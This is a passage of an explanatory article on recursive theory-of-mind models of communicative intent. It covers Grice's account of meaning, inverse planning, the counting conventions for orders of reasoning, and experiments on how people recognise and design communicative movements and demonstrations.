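# Recursive theory-of-mind models of communicative intent: zero-, first- and second-order inference in social interaction

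## Orders of mental-state inference and what it means to communicate an intention

Recursive theory-of-mind models are mathematical models of social interaction in which one party's behaviour depends on a model of the other party's mind, which may itself contain a model of the first party. Psychologists, linguists, economists and roboticists use them for situations where someone acts to be understood, such as when a cyclist drifts across the lane well before a turning so that the drivers behind her know where she is going. An observer can infer the goal behind an action. An actor who expects this can take that inference into account when choosing how to act, and an observer who expects the actor to do this can interpret the action differently.

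Verbrugge (2013), in *Logic in the Lab*, defines theory of mind as the capacity to understand and predict behaviour, other people's and one's own, by attributing mental states such as knowledge, beliefs and intentions. The term goes back to David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. It is a theory in the sense that people cannot observe other minds directly and have to infer their contents from behaviour. These attributions can be nested, and the order of a piece of reasoning is its depth of nesting. Verbrugge defines zero-order reasoning as reasoning about facts about the world, and reasoning of order k + 1 as reasoning about someone else's or one's own reasoning of order k.

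Suppose Ana and Ben are having breakfast, with the fruit bowl on Ben's side of the table. At zero order, Ana wants a banana and reaches for it without considering what Ben knows or wants. Ben uses first-order theory of mind when he sees her reach and thinks "she wants a banana". Ana reasons at second order if she thinks "he thinks that I want a banana". She can then choose her movements to influence what he infers. If she wants him to pass her the banana, she can exaggerate her reach to one side, away from the apples, so that he knows which fruit she wants. If it is the last banana and she doesn't want him to know she wants it, she can wait until he leaves the room before reaching. *Evaluating and Modeling Social Intelligence* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the three orders using very similar thoughts about a banana, and describes zero order as an egocentric viewpoint.

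When a sentence describes someone else's reasoning, the order depends on whose reasoning is being counted. Verbrugge's example of a second-order attribution is "Bob knows that Alice knows that he wrote a novel under pseudonym". The speaker attributes to Bob knowledge of what Alice knows. Bob attributes knowledge only to Alice, so he is using first-order theory of mind. The same applies to the surprise-party example in *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*, by de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, in which Alice believes that Bob doesn't know that Carol is throwing him a party. A reader who uses this to predict Alice's behaviour needs second-order theory of mind, while Alice needs only first-order.

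### Communicative intent

Second-order reasoning serves concealment as well as communication, so it cannot by itself make an act communicative. Accounts of what does usually start with the philosopher Paul Grice. His paper *Meaning* (1957) distinguishes two uses of the verb "to mean". Spots mean measles only if the patient has measles, and nobody means anything by them. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken, and somebody means something by them. Grice calls this second use nonnatural meaning and tries to identify the intention behind it.

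Grice argues that a speaker means something when she intends to produce a belief in an audience "by means of the recognition of this intention". He uses counterexamples to show why weaker definitions fail. A man who leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder intends the detective to suspect B, but he has not told the detective anything. Meaning something also takes more than wanting the audience to see the intention. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and presumably wants her to see that he wants this, but Grice thinks he is showing her this and not telling her. Recognizing the intention must also help produce the belief, which Grice illustrates by comparing two pictures. A photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X will make Mr X suspicious even if he finds it by accident, whereas a drawing of the same scene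 will do so only if he takes it as an attempt to inform him and not as a doodle.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* sets this out as three intentions. The speaker intends

- that the audience come to believe something,
- that the audience recognise this intention, and
- that the recognition be the audience's reason for the belief.

Ana's exaggerated reach fits this account. Ben could have learned what she wanted from an ordinary reach, but an arm that goes too far to one side looks clumsy unless he sees that she did it for his benefit. Similarly, Grice argues that a deliberate frown conveys displeasure as well as a spontaneous one does, provided the onlooker recognizes that it is meant to.

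Several of Grice's successors drop or weaken the third intention. Holding up a rose can remind someone that a woman's name is Rose even if they do not think about the speaker's intentions, and it still looks like communication. The second intention has survived better, and it leads naturally to a recursive model. Communicative intent is the aim of getting an observer to recognise something, usually by recognising that aim. To act on it, Ana has to predict how Ben will interpret each thing she might do. If Ben suspects that she chose the gesture for him, he should take that into account when he interprets it. A full description of her choice therefore includes a description of his interpretation, which includes a description of her choice.

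Grice noticed that his formula looks like a "reflexive paradox" but denied that it was one. Later philosophers found a regress instead. Peter Strawson argued in 1964 that a speaker can have all three intentions and still be hiding something. In the clearest case, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Dennis Stampe, an employee is playing bridge against his boss and wants the boss to win. When he is dealt a good hand, he gives a smile that doesn't quite look like spontaneous pleasure. He intends the boss to notice that the smile is fake, to think the employee hoped it would pass as genuine, and to conclude that the hand is good and that the employee wants him to know it. The boss is right about the hand but wrong about the plan, because the employee wanted him to see through the smile. Strawson proposed a fourth condition to exclude such cases. Stephen Schiffer argued that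 five conditions would be needed, and that each added condition leaves room for a more elaborate deception at the next level.

Grice considered two ways to end the regress of intentions. The first was that the layers stop where human beings can no longer form the intentions. The objection was that this gives no definite stopping point and makes the nature of communication depend on how clever people happen to be. He preferred the second, which simply rules out hidden intentions, but critics found it ad hoc. Schiffer's own solution was mutual knowledge: both people know the thing, know that the other knows it, know that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. He thought the endless series harmless, because someone who knows that Berlin is in Germany also knows that she knows it, and so on. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson objected that finite minds cannot hold infinitely many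 representations. They replaced mutual knowledge with what is "mutually manifest", roughly what both people are in a position to infer, whether or not they ever do. Defenders of mutual knowledge can narrow the disagreement by treating the series as steps that people could take rather than thoughts that they have.

Another, blunter worry is that ordinary conversation feels automatic and nobody seems to make these inferences. Ruth Millikan holds that hearers mostly just believe what they hear, without representing what the speaker intends. Bart Geurts and Paula Rubio-Fernandez reply that a theory can specify what a system computes without specifying how. Squaring a number and doubling the result gives the same answer as doubling the number and multiplying by the original, and a theory of the function need not choose between the two procedures. This reply defends Grice, but it also limits what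 can be learned from testing a recursive model on people. If the model's probabilities match people's answers, the match supports the model's mapping from situations to answers, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone went through the recursion in their head.

### Planning, inverse planning and the recursion

To quantify these ideas, modellers start with an actor who has a goal and some options, each with a value that reflects how well it serves the goal and what it costs. The actor usually, but not always, takes the best option. The standard model of this is softmax choice, in which the probability of an option is proportional to exp(β × value). The parameter β sets how strongly the actor favours the best option. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows the actor picks the best one almost every time. With β = 2 and two options whose values differ by 1, the better option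 is about 7.4 times as likely as the worse one, which gives it a probability of 0.88. Observers also need to allow for imperfect choices, because if they assumed perfect planning, a single clumsy step would permanently rule out the actor's true goal.

The observer then runs the reasoning backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The vertical bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies how plausible each goal was beforehand by how likely someone with that goal would have been to act this way, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This is called inverse planning because the observer reasons from the action to the goal, the reverse of planning. In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023) give the example of a baby who crawls south and so probably wants a piece of candy, though it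 might still be heading for a cupcake. Baker and colleagues (2017) built a model that extends the idea to actors who cannot see everything around them. It jointly infers what a person wants, believes and has seen from their movements, and in two experiments its inferences closely tracked participants' judgments of the same movements.

An actor can also plan around this inference. Someone playing the baby for an audience, and wanting to get across that it is after the cupcake, might go west. For a baby with no audience that is the worse route, but it leaves the candy out of the question. Chandra and colleagues call this inverse inverse planning. Put together, the steps form a chain in which each distribution comes from the one before:

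- P₀(action | goal): the actor plans without regard to any observer.
- P₁(goal | action) ∝ P₀(action | goal) × P(goal): the observer infers the goal by Bayes' rule.
- P₂(action | goal) ∝ P₁(goal | action) × P(action): the actor favours actions from which the observer would infer the right goal. The prior P(action) penalises costly actions, for instance as exp(−α × cost), where α sets how much cost matters.

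P₃ repeats the observer's step with P₂ in place of P₀, and the alternation can continue indefinitely. Wang and colleagues write it as an algorithm, with route length as the cost function.

Suppose a traveller is heading for one of two places, X or Y, which an observer considers equally likely. Route A leads to both, route B only to X and route C only to Y. Travellers who are not trying to communicate their goal mostly follow habit, so P₀ gives route A a probability of 0.8 and the route that leads only to their goal 0.2. (A softmax actor produces these numbers when β times the difference in value is about 1.39.) If the observer sees the traveller take A, the belief in X stays at 0.5, because A is equally likely under both goals. Seeing the traveller take B raises that belief to 1.

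Now suppose the traveller bound for X takes this into account and all routes require equal effort. Route A scores 0.5 and route B scores 1, so after rescaling, the second-order actor takes B with probability 2/3. Averaged over the traveller's choices, the observer's belief in the true destination rises from 0.6 to about 0.83. If B requires more effort, the traveller is less likely to take it. When the prior makes B half as likely as A, the traveller is equally likely to choose either, and a longer detour makes A the more likely choice.

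The actor takes route B 2/3 of the time, rather than always, because the formula makes the actor choose in proportion to what the observer would believe. An actor who maximised that belief would take B every time. A third-order observer of such an actor would then have no basis for an inference if she saw someone on route A, since neither kind of traveller would take it.

The third step adds nothing here. Route A has a probability of 1/3 under either goal, and only travellers to X take B, so the third-order observer assigns X the same probabilities as the first-order observer, 0.5 after A and 1 after B. The fourth-order actor therefore behaves like the second-order one, and the same holds at higher orders. This depends on the symmetry between the goals. If route C is closed, everyone bound for Y has to take A, and observers of different orders reach different beliefs. On seeing A, the first-order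 observer assigns Y a probability of 0.56, the third-order observer 0.76 and the fifth-order observer 0.84. The deeper observers reason from the fact that the traveller did not take B, as someone who wanted X probably would have. Models of word choice rely on the same inference.

The example also shows how far a second-order model is from Grice's account of communication. The second-order actor treats the observer as someone who thinks the traveller is merely getting somewhere. She wants him to form a belief, but P₂ does not require him to notice that she is trying to make him form it. The man with the handkerchief fits this description. An observer who recognises that the actor picked the route for him first appears at order three, and an actor who counts on that recognition at order four. In the symmetrical version, however, those orders produce the same beliefs and choices as orders one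 and two, so a record of who took which route could not show whether the traveller was telling the observer something or only getting him to think it.

All of this assumes that the actor has the right model of the observer. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026), which studies robots whose plans should make their goals easy to read, describes the observer's inference as first-order and the robot's estimate of that inference as second-order. It also adds a function that converts the planning problem as the robot sees it into the problem as the observer sees it. This conversion can determine whether an action communicates the actor's goal. If the observer on the hill thinks that B also leads to Y and that travellers' habits are the same for B as for A, she learns no more from B than from A, and a traveller who takes B for her sake has wasted the detour.

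The recursion also does not determine how many levels of inference to use. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mind Your Theory* that choosing the depth is a separate task that comes before any inference, and that research on language models has mostly skipped it. When they asked GPT-4o which order each question in two existing tests called for, it was nearly always right, so those tests make the required depth obvious. In everyday life, people have to choose the depth themselves. Shallow reasoning can miss malice, while deeper reasoning takes more time and effort and can wrongly see malice in a cooperative partner. The limit on human cleverness made Grice's first way out unattractive as a definition, but psychologists can measure that limit.

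### Ways of counting

Researchers number these steps in conflicting ways. In the chain above, the number marks a position in the sequence, and actors always have even numbers and observers odd ones. De Weerd and colleagues use the number for the highest order at which an agent can reason. A second-order agent can also use first- or zero-order reasoning, and a sender or a receiver can have any number.

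Planning models often use levels in a similar way. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extends the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of planning under uncertainty, by adding models of other agents to the states the planner tracks. The result is the interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP. In the compact version used in *MuMA-ToM* (2024), a test of social reasoning, a level-0 agent tracks only the physical state, while a level-1 agent also tracks the other agent's goal and that agent's beliefs about the physical state.

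Other papers start lower, at −1. Wagner and colleagues assign a "depth of mentalizing" of −1 to an agent that considers only its own policy, and 0 to one that thinks about its partner but not about what the partner thinks of it. In *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015), a level −1 agent acts on an impersonal environment, and each agent assumes that its partner is exactly one level below it.

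Models of word choice start with a literal listener, L0, who interprets words by their dictionary meanings. A speaker, S1, chooses words for that listener, and a pragmatic listener, L1, interprets words by assuming that speaker chose them.

Game theorists count steps of strategic thinking. In level-k models, a level-0 player chooses naively, often at random, a level-1 player gives the best response to level-0 players, and a level-2 player gives the best response to level-1 players. In a game where everyone picks a number from 1 to 100 and the winner is closest to half the average, random choices average about 50, so level 1 picks 25 and level 2 picks 12 or 13. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004), each player instead responds to a mixture of all the lower steps. Camerer, Ho and Chong found that an average of 1.5 steps fits data from many games. If step numbers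 follow a Poisson distribution with that average, as they assume, a step-2 player expects 40 per cent of the others to be at step 0 and 60 per cent at step 1, and picks 17 or 18.

"Level 1" can therefore mean a player who responds to random choices, a listener who reasons about a speaker who reasons about a listener, or an agent who wonders what its partner thinks of it. The table shows how the conventions correspond.

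| Order | What the reasoner represents | Actor–observer chain | Agent labels, I-POMDP, level-k | Counts from −1 | Word choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | The world and its own goal | P₀ (actor) | 0 | −1 | none |
| First | The other's goal or belief | P₁ (observer) | 1 | 0 | L0 |
| Second | What the other thinks the reasoner wants | P₂ (actor) | 2 | 1 | S1 |
| Third | What the other expects the reasoner to infer | P₃ (observer) | 3 | 2 | L1 |

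The match is inexact in two places. A level-0 player in game theory may choose at random, whereas a zero-order actor pursues a goal. A literal listener looks up the meanings of words without considering the speaker's mind, so a strict count of mental states would put L0, S1 and L1 one row higher in the table, at zero, first and second order.

From here on, "order" means the number of nested mental states that a reasoner attributes, as in the first column. "Level" and "step" keep their meanings from the particular models that use them.

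## How people recognise that a movement is meant to communicate

Ben has to notice that Ana is exaggerating her reach for his benefit before he can work out what she means by it. *I Know You Know I'm Signaling* (Royka, Schouwstra and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a scene from the American sitcom *Seinfeld*. A waitress scratches her face with her middle finger while talking to a group of friends, who then argue about whether she was insulting them or had an itch.

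The older explanation relies on ostensive cues and convention. Ostensive cues are signals that show a person he is being addressed, such as eye contact or saying his name. If a woman walks towards you waving, her eye contact shows that she wants to communicate, and you know from convention that the message is in the movement of her hand rather than her legs. People do use such cues. In *Adults mark the communicative relevance of their gestures more for children* (2026), sixteen Italian adults explained logic puzzles to a child and to another adult. They drew attention to more of their gestures for the child, for instance by looking at their own hands, and listeners of both ages were more likely to look at gestures highlighted in this way.

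But the waitress's customers could not tell, even though she made eye contact and used a familiar gesture. Adults also recognise unfamiliar gestures without ostensive cues. Body movement alone is often enough. In *Communicative interactions in point-light displays*, people saw only moving dots, and an average of 91 per cent of them correctly judged whether an action was communicative. *Communicative Interactions Improve Visual Detection of Biological Motion* (Manera, Becchio and colleagues, 2011) found that students were better at spotting a figure hidden among moving dots when it was responding to another figure's gesture. *Real-time body pose non-verbal communication with a consistency-based reliability measure* (2026) introduced a dataset of 157,000 frames covering ten communicative intents, because no benchmark existed for machine recognition of these intents from body pose alone.

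### Movements with no physical purpose

*People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication* (Royka, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposes that observers also reason about goals. People usually assume that a movement has a world-directed goal: the actor wants to do something in the physical world, like pick up a cup. Even when the movement looks inefficient, they keep this assumption and explain the inefficiency by a hidden obstacle, a second errand or a mistake. Royka and colleagues argue that people see a movement as communicative when no world-directed goal would be likely to produce it, and that they expect communicative movements to make this clear quickly.

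They call such movements rare, meaning that people seldom make them while doing something else. A thumbs-up is rare in this sense even though people use it often. Inefficient movements are not always rare. Zigzagging across a car park wastes effort, but people do it when looking for their cars. Repetition can make an ordinary movement rare. Walking to a tree is unremarkable, but walking to it and back three times without carrying or changing anything is hard to explain as an errand. Repetition makes waving and nodding rare in the same way.

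The model is a form of inverse planning that adds up all the physical goals the actor might have:

P(W | a) ∝ Σ P(a | g) × P(g | W) × P(W)

Here *a* is the observed path, W is the hypothesis that the actor has some world-directed goal, and the sum runs over every possible goal *g*, such as each place she might be walking to. The model treats all places as equally likely and calculates how likely someone going to each one would be to take this path. A zigzag that ends at a car still has some probability under W, because walking to the car explains most of the movement. Someone heading to any particular place would be unlikely to pace back and forth, so for pacing every term in the sum is small. The lower the total, the more communicative the movement should look.

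### An anthropologist and a helicopter

To test this, the researchers showed 30 Americans seven-second videos of a white dot moving over a green background. The dot represented an anthropologist on an island, who was either carrying out tasks or communicating with a helicopter overhead. The participants learned that she would be communicating in about half the videos, and rated each of 23 paths from 1 (definitely not communicating) to 7 (definitely communicating).

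The researchers first measured rarity as 1 minus the ratio of the shortest distance between a path's endpoints to the distance travelled. A straight line scores 0 and any path that ends where it began scores 1. This measure correlated with the average ratings at r = 0.80, and at 0.87 in a replication with 30 new participants. In another experiment, the dot always travelled the same total distance but retraced its path a varying number of times. Ratings rose by about 1.4 points per repetition in both the original and the replication.

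This formula actually measures inefficiency, so the correlation cannot show that rarity is what matters. A third experiment gives better evidence. Participants saw each of twelve paths both in open country and closely bordered by lakes, where the twists and turns might be needed to get through. The average rating was 4.64 in the open and 2.99 between the lakes, with a similar gap in the replication, and ratings fell most for the rarest paths. The lakes changed the ratings without changing the paths, so people were not responding only to the shape of a path.

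People might still have given high ratings only because they could not think of a physical explanation. To test this, the researchers showed the original videos to another group without mentioning communication, and asked them to explain what the anthropologist was doing and rate how hard the explanation was to think of. Difficulty had little relation to rarity (r = 0.10). The replication was less reassuring, with a correlation of 0.38 and a confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.83. That counts as reliable by the paper's own rule, although a regression found no significant effect. A lack of alternative explanations may account for some of the ratings, but probably not for a correlation of 0.8.

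The full model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.77, no better than the simple distance formula. It went wrong mainly on two kinds of path. It underestimated the ratings people gave to paths that retraced themselves to their origin, and overestimated those for paths that wandered inefficiently towards one quadrant of the screen. Without these paths, which made up six of the 23, the correlation rose to 0.90.

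Royka and colleagues attribute the misfit to timing, because the model used only its belief at the end of each video. A retraced path shows early on that the walker isn't going anywhere, while a wandering one looks like an ordinary trip for some time. This fits the idea that people should be able to recognise communicative movements quickly. But the explanation came after the results and rests on three paths of each kind, and removing the worst-fitting cases tends to improve any correlation. A stronger test would build the speed of recognition into the model and predict ratings of new paths.

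### Hand movements in the United States and Bolivia

The same researchers then filmed a woman from the mouth down as she stopped stirring a bowl, moved her hands and went back to stirring. She performed six everyday actions, such as wiping her hands, in four versions: ordinary, rare (similar movements made where they served no purpose), repeated three times, and both rare and repeated. On the seven-point scale, rarity raised American participants' ratings by 1.55 points and repetition by 0.82. The effects were at least as large with an actor who did not know the study was about communication. Other participants rated how weird or how familiar the movements looked, and neither set of ratings showed the same pattern.

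The researchers tested whether this depends on culture by working with the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, and with residents of San Borja, the nearest market town. Participants watched pairs of videos, one ordinary and one either rare or repeated, and chose the one in which the woman was communicating. Someone guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Group | Chose the rare movement | Chose the repeated movement |
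|---|---|---|
| Tsimane' (120 people) | 56% | 63% |
| San Borja (40) | 61% | 76% |
| United States (40) | 84% | 91% |

All of these are above chance, though the Tsimane' preference for rare movements is slight. Royka and colleagues warn that the groups may have understood the task differently. An indirect question gave a clearer result. When the woman made a rare and repeated movement, Tsimane' participants said 79 per cent of the time that someone else was in the room, compared with 32 per cent for ordinary movements. The American figures were 95 and 25 per cent. In a final experiment, participants explained what the woman was doing. Among the answers that gave a physical or communicative purpose, 62 per cent of Tsimane' and 81 per cent of American explanations of the rare and repeated movements were communicative.

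In most of these experiments, the researchers had already raised the possibility of communication. In the last one, they did not mention another person, but one of the two practice examples showed someone pointing at something. Such hints matter because a movement with no physical purpose could also be dancing, exercise or ritual. Earlier work found that when neither a physical goal nor communication was plausible, people concluded that the actor just wanted to make those movements. Royka and colleagues found that people returned to communicative explanations once an observer was present. To recognise that a movement is communicative, people therefore need both to rule out physical goals and to have a reason to think that the movement is for someone.

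They suggest that the ability may emerge in infancy, since babies under a year old already reason about physical goals. *Unpacking the Ontogeny of Gesture Understanding* found slower development in a harder task. Its 339 children, aged four to nine, matched adults at recognising that actions on objects were goal-directed, but the older children were better than the younger ones at recognising empty-handed movements as gestures. This was harder because the gestures represented actions, so the children had to recognise both that the movements were gestures and what they stood for.

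### The order of inference this requires

The fitted model calculates how badly physical goals explain a movement and treats whatever they leave unexplained as communication, without describing how people communicate. This requires only first-order inference. The theory is a stronger claim, because an observer who expects the actor to *reveal* that she has no physical goal must expect her to have thought about what observers will infer, which makes the actor second-order and the observer third-order.

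In the recursive model in *I Know You Know I'm Signaling*, an agent can go straight up, straight down, up and back, or down and back, and all the physical goals are at the top. A zero-order actor with a physical goal always goes straight up, while one who wants to communicate chooses each of the four movements with equal probability. A first-order observer who considers both kinds of goal equally likely therefore gives communication a probability of 0.2 when the actor goes straight up and 1 when she does anything else. A second-order actor who wants to communicate takes this into account, going straight up only 1/16 of the time and choosing each of the other movements 5/16 of the time. A third-order observer who expects this lowers the probability of communication after a straight upward movement to about 0.06 and keeps it at 1 for the other three.

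Both observers agree about which movements look communicative, so ratings that follow rarity cannot show which kind of observer people are. The apparent preference for quick revelation is more relevant, but a first-order observer could show it too. She would also favour the retraced paths if her rating depended on how long she had suspected that the dot was going nowhere, and not only on her final belief. Wanting to communicate also usually means wanting someone else to know something. A participant who understood the question this way was attributing a mental state about a mental state, which the model does not include.

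The evidence that actors think about observers is stronger. Royka, Schouwstra and colleagues had people play an online game in which they moved a robot's arm over buttons to fly a spaceship, and had to warn a partner whenever aliens attacked. Players wrongly believed that the partner was another player who could see the arm but not the buttons, and who knew roughly where the buttons were. They got no feedback on their signals. When the buttons were all in the top half of the screen, players kept the arm in the bottom half about 2.2 seconds longer in ten-second intervals with an attack than in those without. When buttons covered the whole screen, players made about 9.6 more repetitive movements in the intervals with an attack.

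The model predicts both strategies. When there are goals in both directions, a second-order actor favours movements that return to where they started. But players also repeated movements when they had empty space to use. Of the signals in the empty bottom half, 85 per cent included repetitive movements, although going there should have been enough. Players may have borrowed repetition from waving. Their use of the empty half is harder to explain unless they considered how their partner would interpret the movement.

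Royka, Heuser and colleagues (2024), in *Emblems and Improvised Gestures are Structured to Guide their Own Detection*, tested more directly how quickly signals can be recognised as communicative. Eighty participants moved a robot around a grid, either to reach a control panel or to signal an alert. The researchers modelled an observer who thinks that someone communicating is equally likely to step in any of four directions, which gives any sequence of *s* steps a probability of (1/4)ˢ. After each of the first four steps, this observer would have thought a physical goal less likely after seeing the participants' signals than after seeing random movements, by 0.15 after two steps and 0.17 after three. People therefore improvise signals that can quickly be recognised as communicative, as a second-order actor would, even by an observer who does not expect signals to be designed that way.

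The same paper examines 271 conventional gestures from 30 countries. Five coders rated how uncommon each movement would be if it were not a gesture, and 259 of the gestures scored above the midpoint. People use several of the twelve exceptions to comment covertly on someone nearby, for example by scratching under the eye to indicate that the person is stealing. This works better if that person thinks the scratch is for an itch. The results fit the theory, but they do not show that anyone designed the gestures with an observer in mind, since easily noticed gestures may simply have been the ones that spread.

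Observers sometimes infer that actors have plans about other people's beliefs. Btesh, Wu and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Action understanding with presentational goals*, extended inverse planning to actors who gain something by changing what others believe about their social goals, for instance by appearing helpful or hostile. Participants inferred both what the actors wanted and how they wanted to look, and the model matched these judgments better than alternatives based on surface features. A third-order observer needs to make this kind of inference, though someone who wants to look helpful may not want anyone to notice that she is trying to. It is not yet known whether people make the same inference when they see an odd hand movement.

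### Speed as a clue to a later goal

Royka and colleagues acknowledge that a movement can have both a physical and a communicative goal. For example, a carpenter can drive in a nail while showing an apprentice how to do it. Researchers use the term sensorimotor communication for signals that are part of practical actions. Sacheli and colleagues (2026) describe it as changing how one performs a goal-directed movement to convey information. An observer then has to decide what the change means.

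Dockendorff, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding others' distal goals from proximal communicative actions*, studied how people interpret communicative movements, using a box that slid across a screen at different speeds towards a near or a far target, both hidden from view. They told participants that the person moving the box had tried to help others guess the target, so the experiment did not test how people detect a signal. When the box slid directly to its target, people took fast movements to mean the far one, which matches how hands ordinarily move faster towards distant targets. In another condition, the box stopped halfway, vanished and reappeared at one of the targets. Each participant still interpreted speed fairly consistently, but about half took fast movements to mean the near target. A second experiment showed that people could tell the speeds apart.

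The split was not entirely stable. In a third experiment, two groups did the task with the vanishing box. One divided as before, but the other tended to take fast movement to mean a far target. People who had first watched the box slide directly to its target were also more likely to read exaggerated speeds this way.

In *Communicative modulations of early action components support the prediction of distal goals* (2024), by the same researchers, the box continued to its target behind a screen. Participants who saw the first part of the movement tended to match fast movements with the far target. When the box instead disappeared and reappeared halfway, participants knew only how long the first part took. Each participant was consistent, but they disagreed with one another. For the most exaggerated movements, ten matched short durations with the far target and thirteen did the reverse. One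 explained that a movement that took longer should mean a longer journey.

An observer can reasonably read a fast movement as indicating either a far target or a near one, and recursive reasoning does not determine which is right. She will infer a far target if she starts from the fact that hands speed up for distant targets, but a near one if she starts from the fact that longer movements take more time. An actor who plans around the wrong starting point will mislead her, and higher-order reasoning will not correct the mistake if each keeps their own starting point.

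## Showing a goal versus simply reaching it

A carpenter whose apprentice is watching may slow down and hold the nail in place for longer than he would if he were only putting up a shelf. *Showing versus Doing* (2016), by Ho, Littman and colleagues, distinguishes doing a task from showing someone how to do it. It gives the example of a cook who makes sure that a learner sees her wash her hands after handling raw chicken. The carpenter and the cook both complete their tasks, but they also plan around what someone else will learn from watching.

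### Teaching by example

The model builds on earlier work about teaching concepts. Shafto and Goodman (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, written with Thomas Griffiths, proposed that teachers choose examples according to what a learner would conclude from them:

P(examples | concept) ∝ P_learner(concept | examples)^α

Suppose you want to teach someone the concept "even numbers up to 202" with three examples. If you drew them at random and allowed repeats, 2, 2, 2 would be as likely as 2, 18, 202, at about one in a million each. But a learner who sees 2, 2, 2 will probably think the concept is "the number 2", while 2, 18, 202 rules this out. A teacher who follows the formula therefore prefers 2, 18, 202.

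The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher prefers informative examples. At α = 0 she chooses at random. At α = 1 she chooses each set of examples with probability proportional to how strongly it would make the learner believe in the right concept. When α is large, she picks the most informative set almost every time.

A learner who knows that a teacher chose the examples can apply Bayes' rule to that choice, and the teacher can anticipate this when choosing them. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, explain that repeating these steps leads to fixed points, where another round of reasoning changes neither the teacher's choices nor the learner's conclusions. In theory, the two then communicate as well as they can.

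### Doing, observing and showing

Ho and colleagues replace the examples with paths through a grid, and the concept with a reward function, which assigns points to each square. The model has three steps.

**Doing.** The actor chooses each move by softmax choice:

P_doing(move | square, R) ∝ exp(Q(square, move) / λ)

R is the reward function. Q is the total reward the actor can expect if she makes this move and then acts as well as possible, with later rewards counting slightly less. Dividing by λ has the same effect as multiplying by β in the earlier formula, so a smaller λ means fewer mistakes. The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its moves.

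**Observing.** The observer assumes that the actor is just doing the task and applies Bayes' rule, treating all reward functions as equally likely beforehand:

P_observing(R | path) ∝ P_doing(path | R)

**Showing.** The actor chooses among paths according to what this observer would infer:

P_showing(path | R) ∝ P_observing(R | path)^α

The actor who shows is therefore a second-order reasoner, and the observer she has in mind is first-order.

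The paper's appendix proves that such an actor prefers some routes even when every route ends at the goal. Suppose there are two goals, X and Y, each two moves from the start, and two routes to X. The first move of the outer route leads away from Y, while the first move of the inner route leads towards both goals. Someone who only wants to reach X has no reason to favour the inner route. But someone who wants Y and makes a mistake is more likely to reach X by the inner route, because she only has to go wrong on the second move. The outer route is therefore better evidence that someone wants X.

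The difference can be small. Suppose people heading for X take each route 47.5 per cent of the time, while people heading for Y stray to X by the inner route 4 per cent of the time and by the outer route 1 per cent. The observer's belief in X is then 0.92 after the inner route and 0.98 after the outer one. The actor is only 1.06 times as likely to take the outer route as the inner one when α = 1, and 1.8 times as likely when α = 10.

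The showing formula also has no penalty for effort. The researchers limit path length and exclude paths that someone doing the task would almost never take, but the formula does not penalize the remaining paths for being longer. This is why the model predicts loops. Suppose a move is twice as likely if the goal is X as if it is Y, and the actor can return to where she started with moves that are equally likely either way. An observer who began undecided gives X a probability of 0.67 after the first pass, 0.80 after the second and 0.89 after the third.

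### Two experiments on a grid

In the first experiment, Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online and analysed data from 59. Participants moved around a grid with three possible goals. The doing group had to reach a particular goal, while the showing group had to show a partner which goal had the reward and earned a bonus based on how well the partner then did. To reach the goal marked &, for example, participants could go right and then up, or up and then right. The second route was clearer because going right first looks like heading for the goal marked #. For each of two goals, the showing group took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 in the doing group, even though the end of either route would have revealed the goal.

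The model predicted no difference between the groups for the goal marked #, in the lower right corner. But people in the showing group changed direction more than once on an average of 0.83 trials, compared with 0.26 in the doing group. They may have zigzagged to show that they were heading straight for the goal, since a zigzag is the closest thing to a diagonal line on a grid. The researchers tested for this difference only after seeing the paths, so it is weaker evidence than the predicted effect.

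In the second experiment, participants had to convey which tile colours were safe, which reaching the goal does not reveal. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points per step, which makes eight possible reward functions. Participants knew which colours were safe. Those in the showing group also knew that someone else would watch their path, use what they learned from it on a different grid, and add to the participant's bonus. The researchers analysed data from 58 of the 60 people recruited.

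The doing group went efficiently to the goal. The showing group visited a greater variety of safe colours and stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, which everybody knew were safe. They also returned to tiles they had already visited, on average 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times in the doing group. The two groups won about the same number of points, so these detours did not cost the showing group money.

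The researchers then compared the full showing model with a model of doing alone. Each model fitted the corresponding group better than the other model did. Random wandering could not explain the showing group's behaviour, because the doing model fitted worse even though λ could be set high enough to produce such wandering. But the fits give little indication of how strongly people favour informative paths, because the best value of α in the showing group was 1 for five of the eight reward functions and 5, 10 and 20 for the others.

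Showing also helped a learning algorithm that did not take teaching into account. Inverse reinforcement learning methods estimate a reward function from someone's behaviour, normally on the assumption that the person is just doing the task. Ho and colleagues gave the paths to a standard algorithm of this kind, which searched for the point values that made the paths most likely. On average, its estimates were closer to the true values when it learned from showing than from doing, whether the paths came from people or from the models.

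### Planning over an observer's beliefs

The original model picks a complete path from a list. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, replaced this with an actor who plans one move at a time and keeps track of both her own position and what the observer currently believes. Each move earns her:

task reward + κ × (observer's new belief in the truth − observer's old belief in the truth)

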